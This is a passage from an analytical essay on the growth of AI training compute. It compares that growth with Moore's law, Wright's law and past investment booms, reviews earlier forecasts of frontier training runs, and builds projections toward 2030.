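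That last match is so close only by luck. The estimate of Gemini Ultra's compute could be off by a factor of five, which would change the prediction for Grok 4 by a factor of ten. The Grok 4 estimate is also uncertain because it relies on vague statements by xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours. To perform 5×10²⁶ FLOP in that time, each chip would have needed to sustain 57% of its peak 16-bit speed, more than the usual 30–50%. Either xAI did some of the work at lower precision or the true amount of compute was somewhat smaller.

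Still, xAI, a newcomer with billions of dollars to spend, did not train a model with ten times the compute expected from the trend. Its cluster could have supported a moderate jump above the trend. All 200,000 chips could have completed Grok 4's estimated chip-hours in 51 days. In 145 days, they could have performed 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP, putting the model about nine months ahead of the trend. A cluster ten times the size of the original Colossus would have cost around $60 billion at the same price per chip, far more than xAI could have funded from its own sales.

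xAI instead put its extra effort into reinforcement learning. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the company's statement that Grok 4 took ten times as much compute for this stage as Grok 3. If the two models had the same pretraining, reinforcement learning made up between 8% and a third of Grok 4's total, depending on which estimate for Grok 3 is right. Grok 4's record may therefore owe nothing to larger-scale pretraining.

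Since then, xAI, now SpaceXAI, has been slow to extend the record. It planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 with 6 trillion parameters, twice the size of the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In April, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. In November, he suggested that Grok 5 might take another two or three months, and it was still unreleased in early December. A smaller model, Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training by June, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). Parameter counts alone aren't enough to calculate the training compute, because xAI hasn't disclosed how much data it used or how many of the parameters process each token.

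To stay on the 4.2× trend, a model released in February 2027 would need about 5×10²⁷ FLOP. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, after renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If all of them were used only for this training run and each sustained 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, they could perform 3.8×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

The rental agreements also give SpaceX a reason not to use all its chips for one training run. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026, and the start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. Together that is $2.3 billion a month, nearly five times the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 cost to train. When xAI trained Grok 4, using its chips to attempt a record run meant doing less other research or serving fewer of its own customers, and by late 2026 it also meant giving up rent from competitors. A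 company with the world's largest data center can now earn a more predictable income by renting chips to other labs than by trying to outdo them.

### Chinese developers and their different supply of chips

Chinese labs can read the same papers and watch the same rivals as American labs, but US export controls limit their access to the best chips. If knowledge and rivalry alone determined the growth rate, training compute would grow about equally fast in both groups. Epoch AI compared the ten largest Chinese models at each point in time with the ten largest from elsewhere, using data up to January 2025 and counting only language and multimodal models. Compute had grown 2.9× a year in China since late 2021, and 4.8× a year elsewhere since 2018. Comparing only the largest model in each group gives 3.1× and 4.2×.

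At the first pair of rates, the gap widens 1.7-fold every year. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the others' current level, which implies that their models were about one-eighth the size. A different trend line gives Chinese growth of 3.5× a year and a lag of a year and a half.

Export controls are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The Chinese trend changes slope in October 2021 in the preferred fit and jumps in April 2021 in the alternative, both before the first broad US controls on AI chips in October 2022. These break dates are imprecise, but Chinese labs also had much less money. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, as estimating that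 American labs have 10 to 100 times the computing resources of Chinese labs.

The controls have probably mattered more as the runs have grown. Epoch AI argues that restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it costly for China to produce chips on the scale that frontier training requires. It also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and buggy, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents. This is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and roughly what Colossus 1 had when it opened two years earlier.

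The comparison is evidence that access to chips and money affects the growth rate, though it can't separate their effects. It also shows that rivals have little need to match one another's training compute to stay competitive. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones in measured capability by an average of seven months, and never by more than 14, much less than the two-year lag in compute. Because labs can compete through better methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, rivalry gives them only a weak reason to keep setting compute records.

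## Comparing AI compute with other technologies that grew steadily

Straight lines on logarithmic charts are common outside AI. The prices of transistors and solar panels have each roughly followed one for about four decades. If these lines have a general cause, it might also explain the steady growth of training compute, and the habits of a few labs would matter less.

### Moore's law as a shared timetable

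Moore's law is the best-known example of steady growth in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He changed the figure to two years in 1975, and the industry later quoted 18 months, according to slides published by JEITA, a Japanese electronics trade association. The slides describe the law as an unofficial schedule for new technology and raise the question of whether "it happened because everyone believed it was going to happen".

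A forecast can be self-fulfilling when many companies have to coordinate. A chipmaker can't shrink its transistors without new machines, materials and measuring tools, which come from different suppliers. A supplier that finishes years early has no customers, and one that finishes late delays the rest. If they all expect the same date, each has a reason to invest in time to meet it. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law heavily because Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment.

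In the 1990s the industry turned the expectation into a formal plan (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department, decided in 1992 to shorten the time between chip generations from three years to two. Hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on a roadmap of the technologies chipmakers would need over the next 15 years, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The 1994 edition still assumed three-year intervals, but the next generation, at 250 nanometers, arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted two-year intervals. Going from 250 to 180 nanometers fits about 1.9 times as many transistors into the same area, so the new timetable raised density growth from about 24% to 39% a year.

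The roadmap gave chipmakers a reason to stay on schedule. Flamm reports repeated calls to slow down and restore profits, but no firm slowed down because each expected its rivals to keep going. The roadmap also made it hard to get ahead of schedule, since the necessary equipment wouldn't be ready. But it could have worked at three-year intervals too, so it explains the regularity of progress better than the rate. It also didn't make prices fall evenly. According to Flamm, the quality-adjusted price of the main type of memory chip fell 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 53% a year from 1995 to 1999.

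AI labs have no such roadmap. Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry whose major producers all coordinated the pace of new technology in detail. Chipmakers could do it partly because a US law gave research consortia limited protection from antitrust rules. AI labs mostly keep the size of their training runs secret. The evidence also suggests that they didn't use a published trend as a common target in place of an agreement. The 2018 analysis for OpenAI reported that compute was growing 11.5× a year. If labs and their suppliers had aimed for that rate, compute would have kept growing at that pace, but it has grown only 4× to 5× a year since.

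### The effort behind Moore's law

Chip progress stayed steady only because the industry kept putting more work into it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that doubling the density of chips now takes about 25 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. That is about 14% more researchers for each of the 25 doublings in between, or 7% a year if a doubling takes two years.

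The *Must-Read* disputes the idea that this shows research getting harder. The latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first, so the gain in transistors per researcher rose more than a millionfold. Research productivity fell only if a doubling counts as the same amount of progress at every scale. On either view, chips did not have to improve at a constant percentage rate.

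Training compute is comparable to the chip industry's researchers, not its transistors, because it is an input that labs increase to get better models. Scaling laws mean that labs have to keep multiplying this input to keep improving their models. The chip industry is therefore a precedent for repeatedly raising an input to sustain progress. But its number of researchers grew 7% a year, which a growing industry can pay for out of normal sales, while training compute has grown about 400% a year.

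The comparison also gives a reason to expect training compute to grow unevenly. A lab that wanted its models to improve at a constant pace would use more compute when its methods were improving slowly and less when they were improving quickly. OpenAI fit that pattern when it used less compute for GPT-5 after new methods had made post-training so productive.

### Wright's law and Sahal's result

Another explanation of steady progress starts from production. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making airplanes fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. If x is this cumulative output, the unit cost is

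cost = B × x^(–w)

where B is a constant and w measures how fast cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(–w). The usual interpretation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

Wright's law doesn't mention time, but Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 how it can produce a straight line over time. Suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially at rate r, so that x = x₀ × e^(rt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

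cost = B × x₀^(–w) × e^(–wrt)

The first two terms are constants, so cost falls exponentially at rate w × r, as a generalized Moore's law would predict.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) examined 62 technologies. Cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than a simple time trend. The examples below come from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which published estimates for 51 technologies.

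| Technology | Yearly growth in cumulative output | Cost reduction per doubling | Yearly cost reduction, by Sahal's formula | Yearly cost reduction, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM memory | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Beer | 16% | 15% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The close match doesn't prove that production causes the savings. When output grows at a nearly constant rate, time and cumulative output rise together, so the data can't show which one causes the savings. The formula fits wind turbines worst, and their output grew much more erratically.

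Sahal's result also leaves open why output should grow exponentially. Part of the answer is that adding up output over the years smooths it. By an approximation that Lafond and colleagues derived, yearly growth in cumulative output varies

√((G – 1) / (G + 1))

times as much as growth in yearly output, where G is the yearly growth factor. For an industry growing 10% a year, that is 22%, so most of the ups and downs disappear. At 5× a year, it is 82%. The latest year then accounts for about four-fifths of everything ever produced, and there is little history to average it with. Even if training compute were a cumulative total, which it isn't, adding it up would barely smooth it.

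Wright's law fits the price of AI chips, which manufacturers can make more cheaply as they gain experience. It fits training budgets much less well, because experience doesn't itself give a company a larger budget. At most, it affects budgets indirectly, when cheaper computing leads labs to buy more of it. Transistor output grew about 1.2% for each 1% fall in price, in logarithmic terms. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year, so for falling prices alone to explain growth of 5× a year, labs would have to buy about 4% more for each 1% fall. The timing doesn't fit this explanation either, since spending on AI chips surged in 2023, before performance per dollar began to improve much.

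### General explanations of smooth progress

People who follow AI have also suggested causes that could make progress smooth in almost any field. Most of these suggestions concern results that researchers have to discover, such as how to fit more transistors on a chip. No company could have bought a chip with a billion transistors in 1975, because nobody knew how to make one. The size of a training run also depends on how much a company chooses to spend. In 2016 Google could have paid for a run a thousand times larger than GNMT, the largest at the time, but chose not to.

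One suggestion is that complicated products improve smoothly because they have many parts. Separate teams work on an aircraft's engines, wings and software at the same time, and good luck with one part offsets bad luck with another. This could also apply to chips, which depend on transistors, circuit design, memory and packaging. But it seems to fit training compute less well, because training compute is the product of only a few factors, and one lab sets most of them together.

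Many small discoveries could also make progress steady. If a field makes N independent discoveries of equal size in an average year, its yearly progress typically varies by 1/√N of the average, or 10% for 100 discoveries. Progress might also get smoother as a field ages, because researchers tend to find the most important ideas early. Improvements in training methods may work like this. But the record for training compute rose in only six main steps in the five years after GPT-3. At that rate, the formula gives a yearly variation of more than 90%, even if every step were the same size.

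Progress might instead be steady because people in a field learn at a fairly constant speed. Labs had to learn how to keep larger clusters running, so knowledge may well have limited how much they could increase compute at once. But xAI broke the record less than two years after its founding, so a newcomer can acquire the necessary knowledge quickly. The slower growth of Chinese models also suggests that access to knowledge isn't enough. The learning explanation is also hard to test, because nobody has a separate measure of what a field knows.

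The remaining possibility is that many fields share some unknown factor. It would be testable only if it sped up or slowed down several trends at once. In 2023, however, chip sales surged while the compute used in record training runs rose much less, even though the two trends are very closely related.

### How steady other technologies have been

Knowing how much scatter is normal in other technologies helps show whether the steady growth of AI compute needs a special explanation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. At many past dates, they estimated each technology's rate of improvement from the previous five yearly changes and projected it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

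Their errors grew as they would if costs followed a random walk with a steady drift. Each year's surprise stays in the level for good, and nothing pulls the cost back to its old line. If K is the typical yearly surprise, the typical error τ years ahead, using m past changes, is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

For transistors, the standard deviation of yearly changes in the natural logarithm of price (K) is 0.24. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of 3.7, while the price itself would fall about 145-fold. Real errors were somewhat larger than this formula implies, because years when the price fell faster than average tended to cluster together, as did years when it fell more slowly.

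Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger surprises. They fitted two curves to this relationship, which give yearly surprises of 0.31 and 0.54 orders of magnitude when extended to a growth rate of 5× a year. Over 13 years, random surprises of that size would typically leave a quantity a factor of 1.9 to 3.2 from its best-fitting line. After allowing for estimation error, the training compute of the largest AI models lies a factor of 2.5 to 4.7 from its line. By this standard, training compute has been about as steady as expected for something growing so fast, or slightly less steady.

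This comparison is rough. The fastest-improving technology in the data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, so both curves have to be extrapolated far beyond the data. The sample also favors orderly trends. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that weren't clearly improving, such as nuclear power, and Lafond and colleagues note that the database draws on experience curves already in the literature. A few of the 53 trends did change direction, but such changes weren't common or large enough to make the forecasts useless.

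### How often records jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Twenty of the trends had a jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke from a well-established trend.

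These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers searched for them. They started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

Jumps of more than ten years occurred in 13 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, but in only two of six trends that measured how well a product did its job. A single buyer can order an enormous ship, such as the *Great Eastern*. It was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for accelerating growth.

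Training compute resembles ship size in that a developer can increase it by paying more and it isn't the purpose of the product, so one would expect it to jump often. Particle accelerators give some reason to expect steadier growth. They are also huge machines that only a few organizations can afford, and AI Impacts found no jump in the energies they reached equal to more than ten years of progress.

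Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate makes them almost impossible in a fast-growing trend. In a trend growing 1% a year, a tenfold increase equals 231 years of progress. In one growing 5× a year, it equals 17 months, and a ten-year jump would require a nearly ten-million-fold increase. The size of a jump also depends on which earlier rate is used. GPT-3 raised the compute record 35-fold in eight months, which put it about a year and a half ahead of a trend of 5× a year, but about 36 years ahead of the slow growth of the previous three years.

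### When an investment boom ends

Because training compute depends so heavily on spending, past investment booms may be a better guide than past inventions. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes how telecommunications companies began a huge expansion in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation. Investors expected demand to grow strongly for years, but it didn't grow enough to use what the companies had built, and the bust began in 2000. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reports that an index of equipment makers' shares fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001.

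Spending by North American operators of fixed networks soon fell too, from $92 billion in 2000 to about $66 billion in 2001, according to Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* (2001). The market research firm RHK expected a further 20% drop in 2002. Caslon, an Australian reference site, says that spending by US telecommunications companies may have fallen 47% that year, back to its 1997 level. The two figures cover slightly different groups of companies, but they suggest that forecasters underestimated the bust even after it had started. Chipmakers, meanwhile, kept the same timetable in their 2003 roadmap as in 2001.

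In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) report that three in four of some 200 booms that required physical construction ended in a bust. The busts typically involved heavy borrowing and a chance for investors to buy shares in companies devoted to one technology, and AI has both. The main difference is that earlier builders added capacity before they had enough paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. That revenue would have to grow 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centers already committed for the next two years.

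A similar bust in AI would slow the growth of compute less abruptly than the telecommunications bust cut spending. If spending on AI chips fell 28% in a year while their performance per dollar rose 49%, buyers would still add 7% more computing power than they had added the year before. If spending fell 47%, they would add 21% less, but their total would still grow because they would keep the chips they already had. A lab could also keep its training runs growing for a year or more by giving them a larger share of its computers. The largest training runs could therefore stay on trend well after spending stopped growing.

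## Forecasting from the trend, and how earlier forecasts did

Each explanation of the trend implies something about how long it will last, so old forecasts offer another way to test the explanations. In an early forecast, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey asked how long anyone could afford the growth that OpenAI had just reported. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy modeled when developers would have enough compute to build AI that transforms the economy. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compares Cotra's assumptions with the answers that about 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave in a 2022 tournament.

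Daniel Kokotajlo forecast a figure for the largest training run of 2024 in a story he wrote in 2021. He reviewed the story five years later with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Lohn and Musser (2022) warned in *AI and Compute* that costs, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many chips would soon end the trend.

| Forecast | Assumed cause | Number | Outcome |
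|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, July 2018 | Growth of 10× a year continues until budgets run out | A $20 billion run by 2022–23 if the trend lasts | Growth slowed first; GPT-4 cost about $40 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | Companies spend what their resources and the prize justify | A $1 billion run by 2025 | Grok 4 cost about $500 million |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Earlier scaling continues | 5×10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 | Gemini Ultra took about 5×10²⁵ |
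| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Costs and chip supply stop the growth | The 3.4-month doubling ends within two to three years | It had already ended; compute kept growing 4× to 5× a year |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | Costs stay close to recent levels | $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024 | GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million |

### Forecasts that used the wrong growth rate

Carey and Lohn and Musser all started from the doubling time of about 3.4 months that OpenAI reported in 2018. If a run now costs K, the most anyone would pay is M, and costs grow by a factor of g each year, then the trend can last

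t = log(M/K) / log(g)

years. For K, Carey took $10 million, a rough cost for AlphaGo Zero including the experiments that preceded it. Compute was growing tenfold a year and its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company might pay $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. At that limit, the trend could last 3.7 to 4.6 years. The US government might pay $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which would allow five to six. Specialized chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

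The trend did end within that time, but not because the money ran out. Lyzhov reported in 2021, in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, that growth had stalled. A run on the old trend would by then have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, which Google could have paid. A forecast that the trend would continue did no better. Carey quotes Greg Brockman telling a congressional committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the same growth for another five years. That would have meant a run of about 2×10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2023, a thousand times the compute of GPT-4.

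Lohn and Musser used Google's cloud prices to estimate the cost of following the same trend. Training a model on the trend line would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would cost as much as US annual GDP. Halving the price of compute every two years would delay that last date by only 11 months. Lohn and Musser also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single training run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they had counted, that point would come only one year later.

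They were right that such growth couldn't last, and they noticed that GPT-3 was already below the trend line. But they also argued that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Compute instead kept growing fast, at a rate companies could pay for. In the formula, if costs grow tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the spending limit shifts the end of the trend by only one year, while an error in the growth rate g can shift it by many years. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of a run grew about 2.9× a year. At that rate, costs would rise from GPT-3's $2 million to $20 trillion, roughly US GDP at the time, in 2035 rather than 2026.

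Lohn and Musser's forecast for GPT-4 was much more accurate. They assumed the model would be a hundred times the size of GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute actually used.

### Forecasts that misjudged spending

The superforecasters underestimated what developers were willing to pay. According to Hadshar, many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that companies were cutting back, and that rapid increases couldn't last much longer. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in the year of the tournament, cost more than their median forecast for the end of 2024. GPT-4.5, pretrained in 2024, cost about eleven times that forecast.

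Carey's limit of $20 billion for a single run remains untested, since no known run has cost as much as $1 billion. The limit was too low as a guide to overall budgets, because OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

Cotra erred in the other direction. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, counting unreleased models, but the largest known runs reached those costs later. Her $1 billion forecast for 2025 was about double the cost of Grok 4, a difference of only about seven months when costs grow 3.5× a year.

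Cotra combined that budget with an assumed 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, while Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1×10¹⁸. The two errors nearly canceled, so her inputs gave a run of 4×10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, close to the roughly 5×10²⁶ used for Grok 4. In 2022, she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold to allow for better chips, bulk discounts and higher utilization. With the original budget, the new estimate would have implied nearly eight times the compute of Grok 4. She also judged a $1 billion run by 2025 less likely because technology stocks had fallen.

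Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) praised Cotra's assumptions about spending and price-performance, but noted that she had ignored the lengthening of training runs. It says her date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks much too late, mainly because she expected methods to improve about 30% a year when they improved roughly threefold. Forecasting training compute well is therefore not enough to forecast what AI can do.

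Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at Cotra's work and extended the growth in model size. His forecast of 5×10²⁵ FLOP matches Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, the largest model available for all of 2024. This match is weak support for his reasoning. Epoch's estimate could be off by a factor of five, and labs were already pretraining Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which took four to nine times as much compute. His story also had the chip shortage easing in 2024, when it got worse, and he agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

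A forecaster extending the trend in early 2020 could have chosen a growth rate anywhere from 3× to 7× a year, depending on the fit to data from before GPT-3. Extended from GPT-3's training compute to July 2025, those rates give 9×10²⁵ and 7×10²⁷ FLOP, an 80-fold range.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI instead estimated how large a training run the world's power, chips, data and networks could support by 2030, leaving aside whether developers would pay for it. For power and chips, it projected the total supply, assumed that one company could obtain 10% to 40% of it, and calculated how many operations that share could perform in a run of two to nine months.

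| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | – | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. A network's layers have to run in sequence, and the training software adjusts the network after each batch of data. Extra chips can process bigger batches, which reduces the number of steps, but beyond a certain batch size this helps little. A large enough model would then need too many steps to finish training in time.

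Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power likely to be the first limit and chips the next. Training compute would reach that figure if it grew 4× a year for six years from Gemini Ultra's level. Epoch AI therefore checked whether physical supplies would allow the trend to continue, but didn't try to explain why it would.

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts of power. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power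 as Llama's.

On the supply side, US data center capacity could grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with other uses taking 60. The company with the largest share of the remaining 30 gigawatts might control a third of it and use 80% of that, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run.

### How those inputs compare with 2026 data

Power has probably grown faster than Epoch AI projected. Its figures imply about 6.5 gigawatts for AI data centers in North America by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 3.3 gigawatts by then. If the world's 16 million H100-equivalents needed as much power per unit as OpenAI's, they used about 17 gigawatts. North America would have needed only a little over a third of that to exceed the projection. Individual sites are at the bottom of the expected range, since the largest AI data centers are just approaching a gigawatt.

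Chip supply is roughly on course. If the world's stock of 16 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6× a year, it would reach about 730 million by the end of 2029. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the stock at the end of 2025, and the same share in 2029 would be 73 to 110 million. Epoch AI's central estimate for a single training run was 100 million, which it thought would support 9×10²⁹ FLOP. At that ratio, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need only about 22 million.

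The assumption that a company devotes 80% of its computing capacity to one training run looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 20% to 50% of the roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the time. For most shares in that range, a lab with 73 to 110 million H100-equivalents could still assemble 22 million for one run, but with much less to spare.

The length of a training run also affects how much power it needs. The 6-gigawatt estimate is based on runs of about 216 days. If runs instead lasted 130 days, near the middle of the range for GPT-4.5, the same compute would need about 9 gigawatts, slightly more than the 8 gigawatts Epoch AI thought one company could obtain.

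Data may become scarce sooner than power. Models that use only part of the network for each token get better results from a given amount of compute, but they need more data. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the increase at about six times as much data per active parameter when only 1 in 32 parameters is active, and estimates that the best dataset size for such a model is about 240 tokens per active parameter. With C = 6 × N × D, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 2.8 quadrillion tokens. That is well inside Epoch AI's range but 70 times the 40 trillion tokens that Meta disclosed for one of its Llama 4 models. Text can be repeated about five times with little loss, but that still leaves a large gap. Developers would have to fill it with video, AI-written text or reinforcement learning, or accept a less efficient model.

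Nothing in the 2026 data brings latency into play. The lowest latency limit is still 6,000 times the compute of Grok 4.

### Building a forecast from its parts

Supply limits give a ceiling. To forecast what a developer will actually do, one can project four quantities separately and multiply them:

C = B × P × T × f

Here B is the developer's yearly spending on compute, P is the number of operations a dollar buys, T is the length of the run in years, and f is the share of the developer's computers that work on the run. The growth factor of C is the product of the growth factors of B, P, T and f.

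Accounts and signed contracts indicate how B will change over the next year or two. Epoch AI puts growth in P at 1.49× a year, but rising rents reduce that growth for a lab that rents its chips. The 30% rise in rents in 2026 alone would cut P by 23%. T can grow until runs are so long that a lab would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months. The share f can't exceed 100%, and it falls when experiments or customers need the chips more.

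Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5× a year is for the cost of a run, which equals B × T × f and so already includes run length. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 for price-performance and by 1.4 for longer runs would count longer runs twice and give 7.3× a year. If f is constant and T grows 1.4× a year, B grows 2.5× a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total spending has recently grown faster than 2.5× a year, which suggests that f has been falling.

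If growth in the cost of a run falls from 3.5× to 1.5× a year and runs stop getting longer, training compute grows 1.5 × 1.49 = 2.2× a year. With f constant, B also grows 1.5× a year, close to the doubling every two years that Cotra assumed after 2025.

| Case | B | P | T | f | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain extrapolation | – | – | – | – | 5.0× | 125× |
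| Components at recent rates | 2.5 | 1.49 | 1.4 | 1 | 5.2× | 142× |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.5 | 1.49 | 1 | 1 | 3.7× | 52× |
| Runs stop getting longer, spending slows | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1 | 1 | 2.2× | 11× |
| The same, but f triples over three years | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1 | 1.44 | 3.2× | 33× |

Extrapolating the trend from Grok 4's training compute gives 6×10²⁸ FLOP after three years, while the slow case gives 6×10²⁷. If the slow case happens, the extrapolation will be too high by a factor of 11, and the largest run after three years will be only as big as the trend predicted for 18 months.

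Someone watching only the largest models might not notice the change for a while, although it would be visible in B immediately. After one year the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.2, which is less than the typical distance of a frontier model from its trend line. After two years they differ by a factor of 5, and the gap clearly exceeds the usual scatter only in the third year.

Uncertainty about chips matters less. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in price-performance is 36% to 66% a year, which changes the slow case's 11-fold growth to between 8-fold and 15-fold. A lab could also hide a slowdown for some time by raising f. If GPT-4.5 used 20% to 50% of OpenAI's chips, the company had room to raise f two- to fivefold, but it could use up that room only once.

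### Forecasts of a slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post, gives a financial reason to expect growth in training compute to slow. It follows the largest training systems from about 24,000 A100s in 2022 to the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for 2026 at a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI would use. Over that period, the systems' speed grew about 3.55× a year and their cost 2.35×. If costs kept growing at that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post calls the 2028 figure borderline plausible but argues that nobody would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had become far more useful by then.

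Once spending stopped rising, growth would fall to 1.4× a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One commenter thought compute was more likely to grow 1.56× a year, because chip output could keep growing 1.3× a year and chips could keep improving 1.2× a year. The commenter also suggested that chip designers might have to accept lower profits if investment stalled. The post's author replied that removing those profits would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would take just under three years off the 22. Cheaper chips would lessen the slowdown, but even at 1.56× a year compute would grow much more slowly than it does now.

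Sevilla and Edelman predicted an earlier but milder slowdown in a 2025 Epoch AI podcast. Yafah Edelman, who leads Epoch AI's data work, expected growth to fall from 5× to between 2.5× and 3× a year within about two years, because runs would stop getting longer. Labs want to release products quickly and still have months of work to do on a model after pretraining. Edelman said labs could keep up the old pace for at least a couple of years by using entire clusters for single runs, but she didn't expect them to.

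Both still thought a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP was likely by the end of the decade. Reaching that from Grok 4 by the end of 2030 requires compute to grow by only 2.6× a year, in line with her forecast. Reaching Epoch AI's figure of 2×10²⁹ FLOP requires 3.0× a year. If Grok 4 was still the largest run in December 2026, reaching those totals in the remaining four years would require growth of 3.8× and 4.5× a year, respectively.

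### The case for continued growth

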